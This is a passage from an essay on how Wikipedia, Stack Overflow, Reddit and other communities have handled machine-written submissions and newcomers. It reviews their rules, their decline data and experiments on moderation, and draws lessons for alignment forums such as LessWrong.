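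The project publishes a list called "Signs of AI writing". It includes stock phrases, promotional words such as "breathtaking", overuse of "moreover", and curly quotation marks in place of straight ones. By 2025 the most obvious phrases were no longer enough to identify AI writing, and volunteers paid more attention to structure, such as constant groups of three. They also looked at behaviour, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes probably did not write them.

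*How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes Wikipedia's deletion page, which warns that these signs should not be the "sole basis" for deciding that a text is machine-written. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the list is advice and that even a high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion. LessWrong, by contrast, automatically rejects posts from newcomers based on such a score.

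Wikipedia's volunteers can treat scores as hints because they have better evidence in the sources an article cites. Under the cleanup guide that 林 describes, they start with a suspicious sentence and check whether its cited source supports it. They then look at the article's first version and the same person's other recent edits to find out how far the problem extends. They should also talk to the editor, and ask whether they used a model if that is unclear. Volunteers can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard.

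In one case, machine-written paragraphs in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French publications that existed but were off topic. The French one was about a different creature. Lebleu told *IEEE Spectrum* that misdescribed sources are now among the problems volunteers find. They are much harder to catch than invented ones, because anyone can search for a title to see whether it exists, but someone has to obtain and read a publication, sometimes in another language, to see whether it has been misdescribed. Another volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with sources, though Lebleu says it also makes mistakes.

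Wiki Education's review *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes spot checks of newcomers' citations in which the sources often did not support machine-written text. Wiki Education, a charity that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, now teaches newcomers to use models to find gaps and sources but not to write articles.

### From quick deletion to a general ban

In 2023 Wikipedia's editors considered a ban on AI too harsh. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explains that existing content policies already dealt with many of the problems that led other organisations to write AI rules. A made-up claim, for example, broke the rule on sources whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the old rules gave editors no way to act as fast as people could now submit text. Ordinary deletion involves a week of discussion, and one reviewer of new articles complained of being "flooded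 non-stop with horrendous drafts". Editors responded with four rules in less than a year.

| In force | What it allows or forbids | What editors need to show |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may delete a machine-written page without discussion | Specific signs that nobody reviewed it |
| 24 November 2025 | People should not use models to write new articles from scratch | Not specified |
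| 20 March 2026 | People may not use models to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions | More than style, before any sanction |
| By June 2026 | Editors may remove one person's contributions without reviewing each | A public discussion that justifies it |

The deletion rule, G15, covers pages whose faults "would have been removed by any reasonable human review". *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes its three signs: "communication intended for the user", such as a chatbot's statement that it is providing the requested article; "implausible non-existent references"; and "nonsensical citations". Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science. The rule is narrow, but it poses little risk to honest writers because it requires evidence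 of neglect. Lebleu called it a band-aid at the time, since less blatant cases still had to go through the week of discussion.

The two-sentence November guideline acknowledged that models can be useful but said they "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". Willison (2025) dates its adoption to the 24th. It did not cover new paragraphs in existing articles, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. Meanwhile, administrators were spending more and more time on reports about language models, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

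Editors replaced it in March 2026, by 40 votes to 2 according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The guideline originally called these changes "refinements", but within a week the wording was "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules.

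German-language Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two-thirds in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The English vote was far more lopsided, but 42 people is a tiny fraction of those the rule binds. Most of them could have taken part, as Ostrom's principle of collective choice requires, but casual contributors and people who had not yet joined were unlikely to hear of the vote.

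The guideline's stated reason for the ban is that machine-written text often breaks Wikipedia's content policies. This reason is about quality, so it would weaken if models became reliable. The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives a different purpose, to protect a "purely human-written corpus", which would remain a reason however good the models were. LessWrong's moderators had both kinds of reason.

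By June, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also let editors revert a person's edits without checking each one, once the community had established that the person had a history of using AI. The edits must match the known machine-written ones in timing and pattern. If the person is blocked, they must have had time to appeal and have no appeal under way. Whoever removes the text must link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite any other editor to restore the text and take responsibility for it. Some good edits will be lost, but the rule shifts the work of checking to people who want to keep them.

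Software now also intervenes earlier. Since December 2025 a filter has logged edits that may contain machine-written text, and since September 2026 the editing page has warned users who paste text that still contains hidden data from a chatbot. This warning can correct an honest beginner before anyone has to reject their work.

Enforcement still depends on people's judgement. The March guideline says some editors "may have similar writing styles to LLMs" and tells others to check whether the text follows the content policies. This does not prevent every false accusation. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written. Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Foundation both rejected their complaint. This is one side of one case, but the editor knew where to appeal, and a newcomer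 may not.

### What alignment forums can use

The findings on newcomers apply only partly to LessWrong. An encyclopedia with millions of articles needs many editors, whereas a forum mainly needs good posts and has a limited number of readers. The two sites' newcomers also differ. About 80% of Wikipedia's were editing in good faith, but in spring 2023 LessWrong's moderators found only about a fifth of new users' comments good enough. These are different standards, since someone can be sincere and still have nothing useful to say about alignment. A forum can therefore lose many newcomers without losing much good work, though it can't tell how much it has lost just by counting them.

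Conversation after a rejection probably matters on both Wikipedia and LessWrong. Stock reasons and automatic rejection save LessWrong's moderators time, as Huggle did for Wikipedia's volunteers, but they also leave many authors without a reply. A forum has fewer alternatives to rejection, because nobody can repair a stranger's post the way a Wikipedia editor can fix a paragraph. A forum could instead adapt Wikipedia's rule on presumptive removal by letting an established member who finds something valuable in a rejected post ask for its return and take responsibility for it in the discussion. The moderator would not have to read the post again, and the author would have someone to talk to.

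The blind check of LessWrong's rejections described earlier could follow Halfaker and colleagues by sampling from each half-year since 2020 and hiding the dates from the raters. Their grades would then also show whether newcomers have become worse. The raters would need to know several branches of alignment research, and even Wikipedians struggled to agree on more than a rough division.

G15 would be easy to adopt. References to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks are as good a sign of neglect in a research post as in an encyclopedia article, and a moderator can explain a rejection on those grounds in one sentence. The rule would catch careless authors but miss those now more common on LessWrong, who have spent months with a chatbot and tidied up the result.

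Wikipedia differs from alignment research discussion in that it relies on checking sources. Its articles may contain no original research, so every claim should already appear in some published work. A volunteer who knows nothing about beetles can compare a sentence about them with the page it cites and remove it if the two do not match, without having to decide whether the sentence is true.

Moderators can check part of an alignment post in the same way. If the author writes that an earlier paper found deceptive behaviour in a model, a moderator can open the paper. But no earlier source contains the author's own contribution. A new argument about how a future system might behave could have flawless references and still be wrong at a crucial step, and a moderator has to understand the argument to find the error. If a forum required a source for every claim, as Wikipedia does, it would exclude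 the research it exists to discuss as well as the machine-written theories.

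## Stack Overflow: strict curation and the loss of its questions

Readers of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, can often check an answer by running the code, so the site never needed Wikipedia's rule that every claim must have a source. Its users have built an archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers since 2008. They have always been strict about what belongs in it, and still are, but hardly anyone asks questions there now.

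### Points, powers and closed questions

Anyone with a Stack Overflow account can ask or answer questions. Other users vote on each post, and upvotes earn its author reputation points. A user needs 15 points to upvote, 50 to comment and 125 to downvote, according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* by Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026). With more points, users can edit other people's posts and vote to close or delete them. Stack Overflow is the largest of 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network, and each site also elects a few moderators who can act alone, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* by Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025).

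LessWrong's moderators read a newcomer's first post before it appears. For most of its history, Stack Overflow published a newcomer's first question immediately and withheld only the power to judge other people's posts. Since June 2024, experienced users have been able to review some first questions before they appear, in an area called the Staging Ground. They can also close a public question that is off topic, unclear or a duplicate. Nobody can add an answer to a closed question, but a duplicate gets a link to the earlier question.

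These rules mainly serve people who arrive through a search engine. One long-standing user told Wu and colleagues that the goal was to help future visitors, beyond resolving one person's problem. A former moderator valued being able to read the top one or two answers instead of the hundred posts of an ordinary forum. But the person asking wants help now, and a beginner may not recognise their problem in an old question that uses different words. An answer to a common question can also keep earning points for years, while patient help for one confused beginner earns very few.

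The evidence on how newcomers fared is limited. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle. The obstacles included closure, unexplained negative scores and getting no reply. Getting no reply is discouraging but not hostile, and some of the unanswered questions were probably impossible to answer. The figure also doesn't show how many of the new users gave up, which Halfaker and colleagues measured for newcomers on Wikipedia.

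### From 200,000 questions a month to under 1,000

Anyone can count the questions with the network's public query tool. PPC Land published the figures up to July 2026, and KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) has newer figures.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the highest month | 207,204 |
| 2016, the highest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
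| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

October 2026 had 808 questions by the 24th, so it was heading for about 1,000.

The tool leaves out deleted questions, and people have had longer to delete old ones, so the real decline is probably a little steeper. Figures for the same month also vary with the date of the query. The count for July 2026 had fallen to 1,175 by late October. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions, PPC Land 3,314 and KIberblick 4,166. The latest of these counts is the highest, which deletions can't explain. Users may have restored some posts, or the database copies may have differed. These discrepancies have little effect on the overall decline of more than 99%.

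When ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, the monthly count of new questions had already fallen by nearly half from its peak, to 109,120. The fastest sustained decline before ChatGPT was about 15% a year, from a pandemic high in 2020 to 2022. At that rate, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, but it received only 108,981. Even on this generous assumption, the older trend accounts for only about two-fifths of the questions lost between 2022 and 2025.

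### How much of the fall was due to ChatGPT

A sharper test needs sites that resemble Stack Overflow but were less exposed to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used four. Two were Stack Exchange sites for mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They fitted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, from January 2022 to May 2023 with

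log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β × treated*ₚₜ* + error.

Here α*ₚ* absorbs the lasting differences in size between sites, and λ*ₜ* absorbs anything that affected all of them in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites. The estimate was −0.163, an average fall of 15%. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

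The method assumes that activity on the five sites would have moved together without ChatGPT, as it roughly had during 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound on the fall, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and ChatGPT probably drew some questions from the mathematics sites too. But for questions alone, the average fall was 10%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The comparison works only for the first months, because models soon became good at mathematics and widely available in Russia and China.

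The site seems to have lost good questions as well as bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked the votes each post had received five weeks after it appeared. The share with negative scores stayed flat, when it should have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly absorbed bad questions. Duplicates made up an estimated 3% of posts, too few to explain much of the loss.

Votes show whether readers liked a question, not how hard it was. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where models had the most training data.

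Advanced questions make up a rising share of the total, but people ask fewer of them. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to around 2,000 in December 2025.

In a working paper described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Neha Sharma and Simin Li called a question novel if its tags, the subject labels that users give it, had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700. Within seven months, 40.9% of questions were novel, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

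Sharma concludes that people still have a role in solving problems nobody has solved before. That was a fair reading of 2023, though new questions replaced only about one in six of those lost. The measure also overstates novelty, because any new product creates new combinations of tags, even for simple questions. A tag for OpenAI's API was among the fastest growing in Han and colleagues' data. By September 2026, when there were 969 questions of every kind, little of the increase remained.

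### Who stopped coming

Studies differ on which users left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posts fell by only 8% among people who had never posted before, about 22% among those with one to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more. The most experienced users cut back mainly on answers. Burtch, Lee and Chen, using a different method, found a sharp fall among new users. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

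The studies may disagree partly because one counts first visits and another counts return visits. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) summarises work by Junlei Du and colleagues, who followed seven smaller Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. On the two sites with the most code, Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell from 11.5% to 6.0%. Among the most active users, it fell from 57.7% to 54.1%, which could be chance. The share of people asking for the first time fell about equally on all seven sites. So newcomers still tried the code-heavy sites once, but fewer came back, which fits the small early fall in first posts on Stack Overflow.

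This kind of loss takes time to notice because the regulars remain and the site looks much the same. But regulars eventually leave. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users who answered one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024.

### Did hostile moderation kill the site?

Many programmers blame the decline on the site's own users. When the question count fell below 1,000, commenters on the discussion site Hacker News complained that users closed questions too fast, constantly called them duplicates and were rude to beginners. The decline began years before ChatGPT, which gives their explanation some support.

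Some of the early decline would have happened however kind the moderators were. The site is meant to answer each question once, so as the archive grows, more people find what they need without asking. Experts were also leaving, for reasons nobody has established. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a smaller site in the network, for developers using the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, users with 10,000 or more points wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022. The share of answered questions with an accepted answer also fell far more before 2022 than after.

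The best evidence against the hostility theory of the collapse since 2022 comes from sites with the same rules. The mathematics sites and the Russian Stack Overflow have the same system of points and closing, yet they declined much less in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Among the seven sites that Du and colleagues followed, activity fell by around 80% from its 2020 peak on the two about code and by about 40% on Cooking and Travel. People may be ruder on some sites than on others, but there is no obvious reason why programmers would have become so much ruder in December 2022.

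The fall was also larger for widely used programming languages, which is consistent with either ChatGPT or strict curation as the cause. ChatGPT had seen more of those languages in training, but they also have more old questions, so a beginner asking about one is more likely to run into a duplicate. The timing and the comparison with other sites separate the two explanations.

Moderation may still have affected how readily people left. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's developer communities over the same period, which they attribute to stronger social ties there, according to Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025). *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) covers factual questions on Reddit more broadly and rules out a fall of more than 3.4%, although it cites another study that found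 an 8.3% fall in advice communities. Reddit differs from Stack Overflow in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of moderation. But it suggests that people keep asking one another questions when they get company as well as answers, and Stack Overflow's rules were designed to minimize conversation.

Hostility therefore probably contributed to the long decline and left people with little reason to stay, but it cannot explain the speed of the collapse. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the company's surveys. A chatbot replies in seconds, faster than even the friendliest volunteer, and never closes a question.

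### The answer ban and the strike

Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with it. Newcomers had begun pasting in its answers to earn reputation points quickly, often without testing them. The points had worked as an incentive because a good answer took knowledge and effort, but now people could earn them with neither. Readers could test the code by running it, but that takes longer than pasting it. The announcement received a net 5,249 upvotes, a record for the network's policy discussion site.

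On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange, the company that owns the network, privately told moderators to stop suspending users on suspicion of posting machine-written text. The public version, released a day later, conflicted with the private one. In the private version, which it later released, the company said that detectors had "egregious false detection rates" on its sites (Stack Exchange, 2023). The company also worried that moderators were driving newcomers away.

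The company was right to distrust the detectors of 2023, as their results on essays by non-native speakers showed. But moderators said they relied mainly on other signs, and the new policy restricted those too. The company could have addressed its worry about false accusations by requiring better evidence for each removal, which is roughly what it agreed to after two months of conflict.

The strike began on 5 June. Moderators planned it in a private chat, elected representatives and published a letter that 125 of them signed. Many ordinary users joined. The strikers stopped closing posts and handling reports. On Stack Overflow the queues filled at once, and spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, as one organiser told IT Brew (2023). The company had also stopped releasing its regular public copy of all questions and answers, to keep AI companies from profiting from it. The strikers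 added the return of this copy to their demands, according to DevClass (2023).

Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August, and the strike ended five days later. Under the terms quoted by DevClass, moderators may now remove a post on "a single strong indicator of GPT usage, or on several weaker indicators". The moderators' representatives asked the company not to publish the indicators. Secrecy makes them harder to evade but also makes removals harder to contest. Wikipedia's volunteers chose to publish their own list of indicators.

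### Who may make the rules

Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside authorities should let users make their own rules. Stack Overflow did well on most of the other principles. Its monitors were users, its communities elected their moderators, and members earned powers by contributing. But all of this depended on a company that could overrule them. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning, and several other moderators then resigned. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the dispute over AI would probably not have led to a strike in 2015, but by 2023 too many people had stopped trusting the company.

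Wu and colleagues interviewed only 14 of the 195 people they contacted, and recruited partly through a chat server set up for the strike, so strike supporters are probably over-represented. They also analysed 2,070 public messages, which include similar complaints and a proposal that moderators get at least seven business days to review any network-wide rule.

The threat to leave was weak because a community cannot easily take its archive and its place in search results with it. Some users had built a non-profit alternative, Codidact, after the Monica affair, but few followed. "Communities don't migrate," one of them said. "Communities fragment." In May 2024, the company announced a deal to supply OpenAI with the site's content. The announcement's score fell to −1,065, and some contributors defaced or deleted their own answers. Any say the strike had won over moderation did not extend to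 the company's use of the archive. When Wikipedia editors objected to machine-written summaries, by contrast, the Foundation dropped them within the month.

The ban stayed in place but did not keep machine-written text out. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words typical of chatbots and finds that they became more common in answers, especially on sites with more code. Part of the rise came from 9,573 regular authors who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release. Some of them may have picked up the vocabulary rather than posted machine-written text. Still, LessWrong's moderators also found established users harder to police than new ones.

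According to the University of Florida, the researchers Shan and Qiu think communities like Stack Overflow would do better to allow moderated use of AI than to ban it. Allowing it might have produced more answers, but it would have done little to bring back the people who ask questions, since they can already get an answer from a chatbot without waiting for someone to post one.

### When something easier comes along

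Stack Overflow kept its standard but lost its contributors. Its voters, moderators and closing rules dealt with what people posted but gave no one a reason to post. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes an October 2026 statement in which the company's head of community replied that the site's death was exaggerated. The company says that developers still visit to verify machine-written answers and that its archive helps train and improve the models. But an answer in a private chat adds no page for the next person to find, so the archive will be less and less help with software that appeared after people stopped asking questions on the site.

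Alignment forums have the opposite problem for now, with more submissions than people can read. Someone who asks why a program crashes wants only an answer. An author who posts an argument about AI wants other researchers to read it and perhaps be persuaded, and a chatbot can't provide that. Chatbots have even been sending authors to LessWrong. The collapse of Stack Overflow is therefore poor evidence that a high bar for posts will empty an alignment forum.

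The risk is greater for the parts of a forum that resemble Stack Overflow. LessWrong sends beginners to open threads for basic questions, but a beginner can now ask a model instead. This saves members time, but answering such questions also helps them get to know newcomers and correct them early. An author can also ask a model to criticise a draft before any person has seen it. Programmers often discover that an answer is wrong when their code fails. Someone with a confused idea about alignment can discuss it with an encouraging model for months, and may first hear an objection in a moderator's rejection message.

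## Experiments on newcomers, votes and removals in online communities

Usenet was a network of discussion groups that predated the web. Every September a new class of American students got access, broke the groups' customs and annoyed the regulars. Over the following months the students learned the customs or left. In late 1993 commercial internet providers began selling access to anyone, and AOL, one of the largest, connected its customers in March 1994. Beginners then arrived all year round. The regulars felt that their community never recovered, and called the period the Eternal September.

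People who run forums still fear a repeat. But the story comes from the regulars, who had reasons to dislike the change, and it has no comparison group. Reddit later provided better evidence. Its administrators used to automatically subscribe every new user to certain subreddits, the site's topic communities.

### Communities that survived a flood

One of these defaults was NoSleep, where people post horror stories and readers must treat every story as true, so even praising a "nice story" breaks the rules. NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers when it became a default on 7 May 2014. That number doubled within a month and passed two million within a year, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, a blog post about the research.

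Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 members of NoSleep, most of whom thought it had grown without getting worse. They gave much of the credit to the moderators, about a dozen at the time, who agreed on announcements in a private forum and enforced the rules strictly. Ordinary members helped by downvoting rule-breaking comments until the site hid them. Software flagged obvious violations, put a reminder of the rules in the empty comment box and limited each author to one story a day.

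Some members disliked the effects of the strict rules. After the surge, the moderators tightened the rule on believable stories to exclude demons and vampires, and one frustrated writer now contributes less. Another member liked the absence of trolls but found the comments artificial. Reddit users interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) also said that subreddits need stricter rules as they grow, and that these rules push out amateur work and casual conversation. Kiene and colleagues could recruit only one former member, so they heard little from people the surge had driven away. NoSleep's rules are also unusually easy to enforce, because a moderator can see at a glance that a comment doubts a story. A faulty step in an argument about AI is harder to spot.

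In *Better When It Was Smaller*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) used more than 45 million comments to study ten subreddits that became defaults, including NoSleep. The average comment score dipped by about a third of a point around the time of the change, but over the following year it was about a third of a point higher than before. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the subreddits' topics did not drift towards those of Reddit as a whole. NoSleep's surge was also briefer than its subscriber count suggests, since the number of people commenting each month jumped when it became a default but grew by only 8% over the next year.

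The higher scores are weaker evidence of quality than they look. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so it tends to rise when more people read and vote. Scores were also rising on Facepalm, a subreddit that never became a default. Lin and colleagues also did not separate newcomers' votes from those of existing members. If thousands of beginners joined an alignment forum and upvoted one another's introductory posts, the forum would look healthy by this measure.

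Growth did concentrate people's attention on the same discussions. Lin and colleagues linked any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month. The share of users with *k* such links fell roughly as *k* to the power −α, so a smaller α means that more users crowded into the same discussions. In their fitted model, α is proportional to the number of monthly commenters to the power −0.156, so tenfold growth reduces α by about 30%. On a research forum, this crowding could leave a newcomer's sound post unread even if the moderators approved it.

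Reddit chose popular subreddits as defaults, and smaller communities may cope less well with sudden growth. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which such growth disrupted small communities more than large ones.

### Posting the rules where newcomers can see them

In 2016 the moderators of r/science, a subreddit for discussing new research, were removing about 52% of newcomers' comments. The subreddit had 13.5 million subscribers and roughly 1,200 volunteer moderators. Displaying the rules might have prevented some of the bad comments, or it might have frightened people away.

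J. Nathan Matias tested this with the moderators for 29 days. Software pinned a notice to the top of randomly chosen discussions, listing the rules, the penalties for breaking them and the number of moderators. The moderators changed the page's code so that they could not see which discussions had the notice, which kept it from influencing their decisions. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports the results and was updated in 2019 to accompany the full paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Across 2,190 discussions and 18,264 newcomer comments, the notice made newcomers' comments 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%.

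These two effects affect the moderators' workload in opposite directions. Suppose that without the notice, newcomers would write 100 comments and moderators would remove 52. If the notice raises the number of comments to 170 and the removal rate falls to 44%, moderators would remove about 75, or 23 more, while acceptable comments would nearly double from 48 to about 95. This suited r/science, which had plenty of moderators, but it would suit a forum with three or four moderators much less.

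Matias could observe only people who commented. The notice may have improved people's behaviour or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway, and some conscientious newcomers may have stayed away while others took their place. The discussions without a notice had no pinned comment at all. Since half of the discussions that moderators allowed had two comments or fewer, some of the extra participation may have come from the notice making an empty page look occupied.

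The notice's wording may matter a great deal. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) includes 24 live question-and-answer sessions with scientists that the published figures leave out. In those sessions, the notice *reduced* newcomers' comments by about 65%. With so few sessions, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 10% to 86%, and Matias had not planned this comparison in advance. The notice used in these sessions was longer than the one used elsewhere, did not say how many moderators there were, and invited students and academics to display their credentials. Matias suggests that the emphasis on expertise may have convinced some people that the community was not for them.

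LessWrong's 2023 notice, which compared a first post to a university application, seems closer to the discouraging version. The site's moderators could have shown it to a random half of newcomers, which would have answered Raemon's question about whether it put people off.

Reminders of rules do not work everywhere. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, before they used an imitation social media feed. None of the messages, which included reminders of what others do and approve of, significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. An imitation feed has no moderators who might delete a comment, whereas the r/science notice told newcomers that there were many.

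On r/science, a comment counted as following the rules if moderators left it up, but it could still be wrong about the science. Language models make rule-following an even weaker sign of accuracy, because a newcomer can paste the rules into a chatbot and, without thinking any harder about the subject, get a comment that follows all of them.

### What a small gate costs

Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, even though up to 97% of vandalism comes from people without one. Editors have often proposed requiring an account. Creating one takes little time, so the requirement seems likely to stop vandals and hardly anyone else.

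In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) examined 136 wikis on Wikia (the host of the fan wikis described earlier) that suddenly began requiring accounts. They compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing each its own curved trend over time, and measured the jump when the rule took effect. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

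| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text (each word counts once for each of the next seven versions it survives) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The requirement was very effective against bad edits, but the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one prevented (208 good and 34 bad a week). The small gain in new accounts is doubtful, because it disappears when Hill and Shaw leave out the largest wikis.

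People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the change only required them to log in. Their unreverted edits fell by about 37% and their lasting text by about 38%. They had less vandalism to repair, but that should have left them more time to write. Hill and Shaw conclude that edits by strangers, including poor ones, prompt regular members to work on a page. A beginner's confused question on a forum can likewise lead an expert to write a clear answer.

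The wikis' administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it, and they may have acted when activity was unusually high and about to fall anyway. Hill and Shaw found no sign of this but could not rule it out. The effect also varied, with good edits rising on 50 of the 136 wikis. Hill and Shaw cite other evidence consistent with the average effect. A citizen-science project received over 60% more contributions when it did not require accounts, and in an unpublished Wikimedia study, asking people to register cut productive editing by 25% to 30%.

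This is the most direct measurement of how many good contributions a gate loses, but the ratio of six good edits lost for each bad one prevented would not carry over to a forum that receives mostly bad submissions. On the typical wiki, good edits outnumbered bad ones by 14 to one before the change. In spring 2023, LessWrong rejected about nine comments a day and accepted two or three. At those rates, a hurdle that stopped 77% of the bad comments and 34% of the good ones would have prevented about eight bad comments for each good one. That ratio is far better, but the forum would still lose a third of its good comments, and one good research comment may be worth much more than a typical good edit to a fan wiki.

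LessWrong also requires much more of newcomers than an account, so its rules could deter a larger share of them. Since Hill and Shaw published in 2020, language models have made such requirements easier to meet for people who care little about the result, but a busy academic with one useful correction may still decide not to bother.

### One early vote

A forum that accepts most submissions has to rely on votes to sort them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) tested whether early votes distort later ones. Over five months, they gave some new comments on a news-discussion site a random upvote or downvote and left others alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, and the site, which the researchers could not name, worked much like Reddit.

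The artificial upvote made later readers 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether the opinions came from friends or enemies. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the downvote and others corrected it, so the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor concludes that a high score need not mean high quality.

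The pattern was different on Reddit. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that a random upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% but made no difference to comments' scores. A random downvote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' scores by 37%. Reddit's software hides badly rated comments, so part of the drop in comments' scores may have happened because fewer people saw them, rather than because readers copied one another's opinions.

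In both experiments, early votes could shift a score, but the results differed on which votes had this effect, so neither experiment predicts what would happen on LessWrong. A 25% rise is small compared with the difference between an admired post and an ignored one. It matters more near a threshold, such as those that trigger LessWrong's limits on commenting, especially since one established member's vote there can count for several points. Stack Overflow's points would also preserve the effects of lucky or unlucky early votes.

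### What downvoted authors do next

Moderators often hope that commenters will learn from downvotes. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied whether they do, using 42 million comments from CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. The researchers could not assign votes at random, so they looked for pairs of similar commenters who had written similar comments, where readers had rated one comment well and the other badly. To judge whether comments were similar, they trained a statistical model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They also matched commenters on how much they had posted and how readers had rated their earlier comments.

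People whose comments were badly received wrote worse ones afterwards, judging by the text of their next three comments. They posted about 30% more often than before and were more likely to downvote others in the following week. People whose comments were well received posted about 20% more often but did not write better. People who got no response posted 15% less often and were the most likely to leave.

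Readers also seemed to hold a bad comment against its author. On CNN, the author's next comments in the same discussion got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their text. Some of that gap may come from the model, whose predictions correlated only 0.22 with the real votes. This weakness also affects the main result, because a sarcastic comment and a sincere one can contain much the same words. If readers downvoted the sarcastic one, its author may have gone on being sarcastic even without the downvotes.

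"Badly received" was also relative to each site. It meant a share of upvotes in the site's lowest quarter, which was 73% or less on CNN and 96% or less on Breitbart. Many of the supposedly punished authors had therefore received far more upvotes than downvotes.

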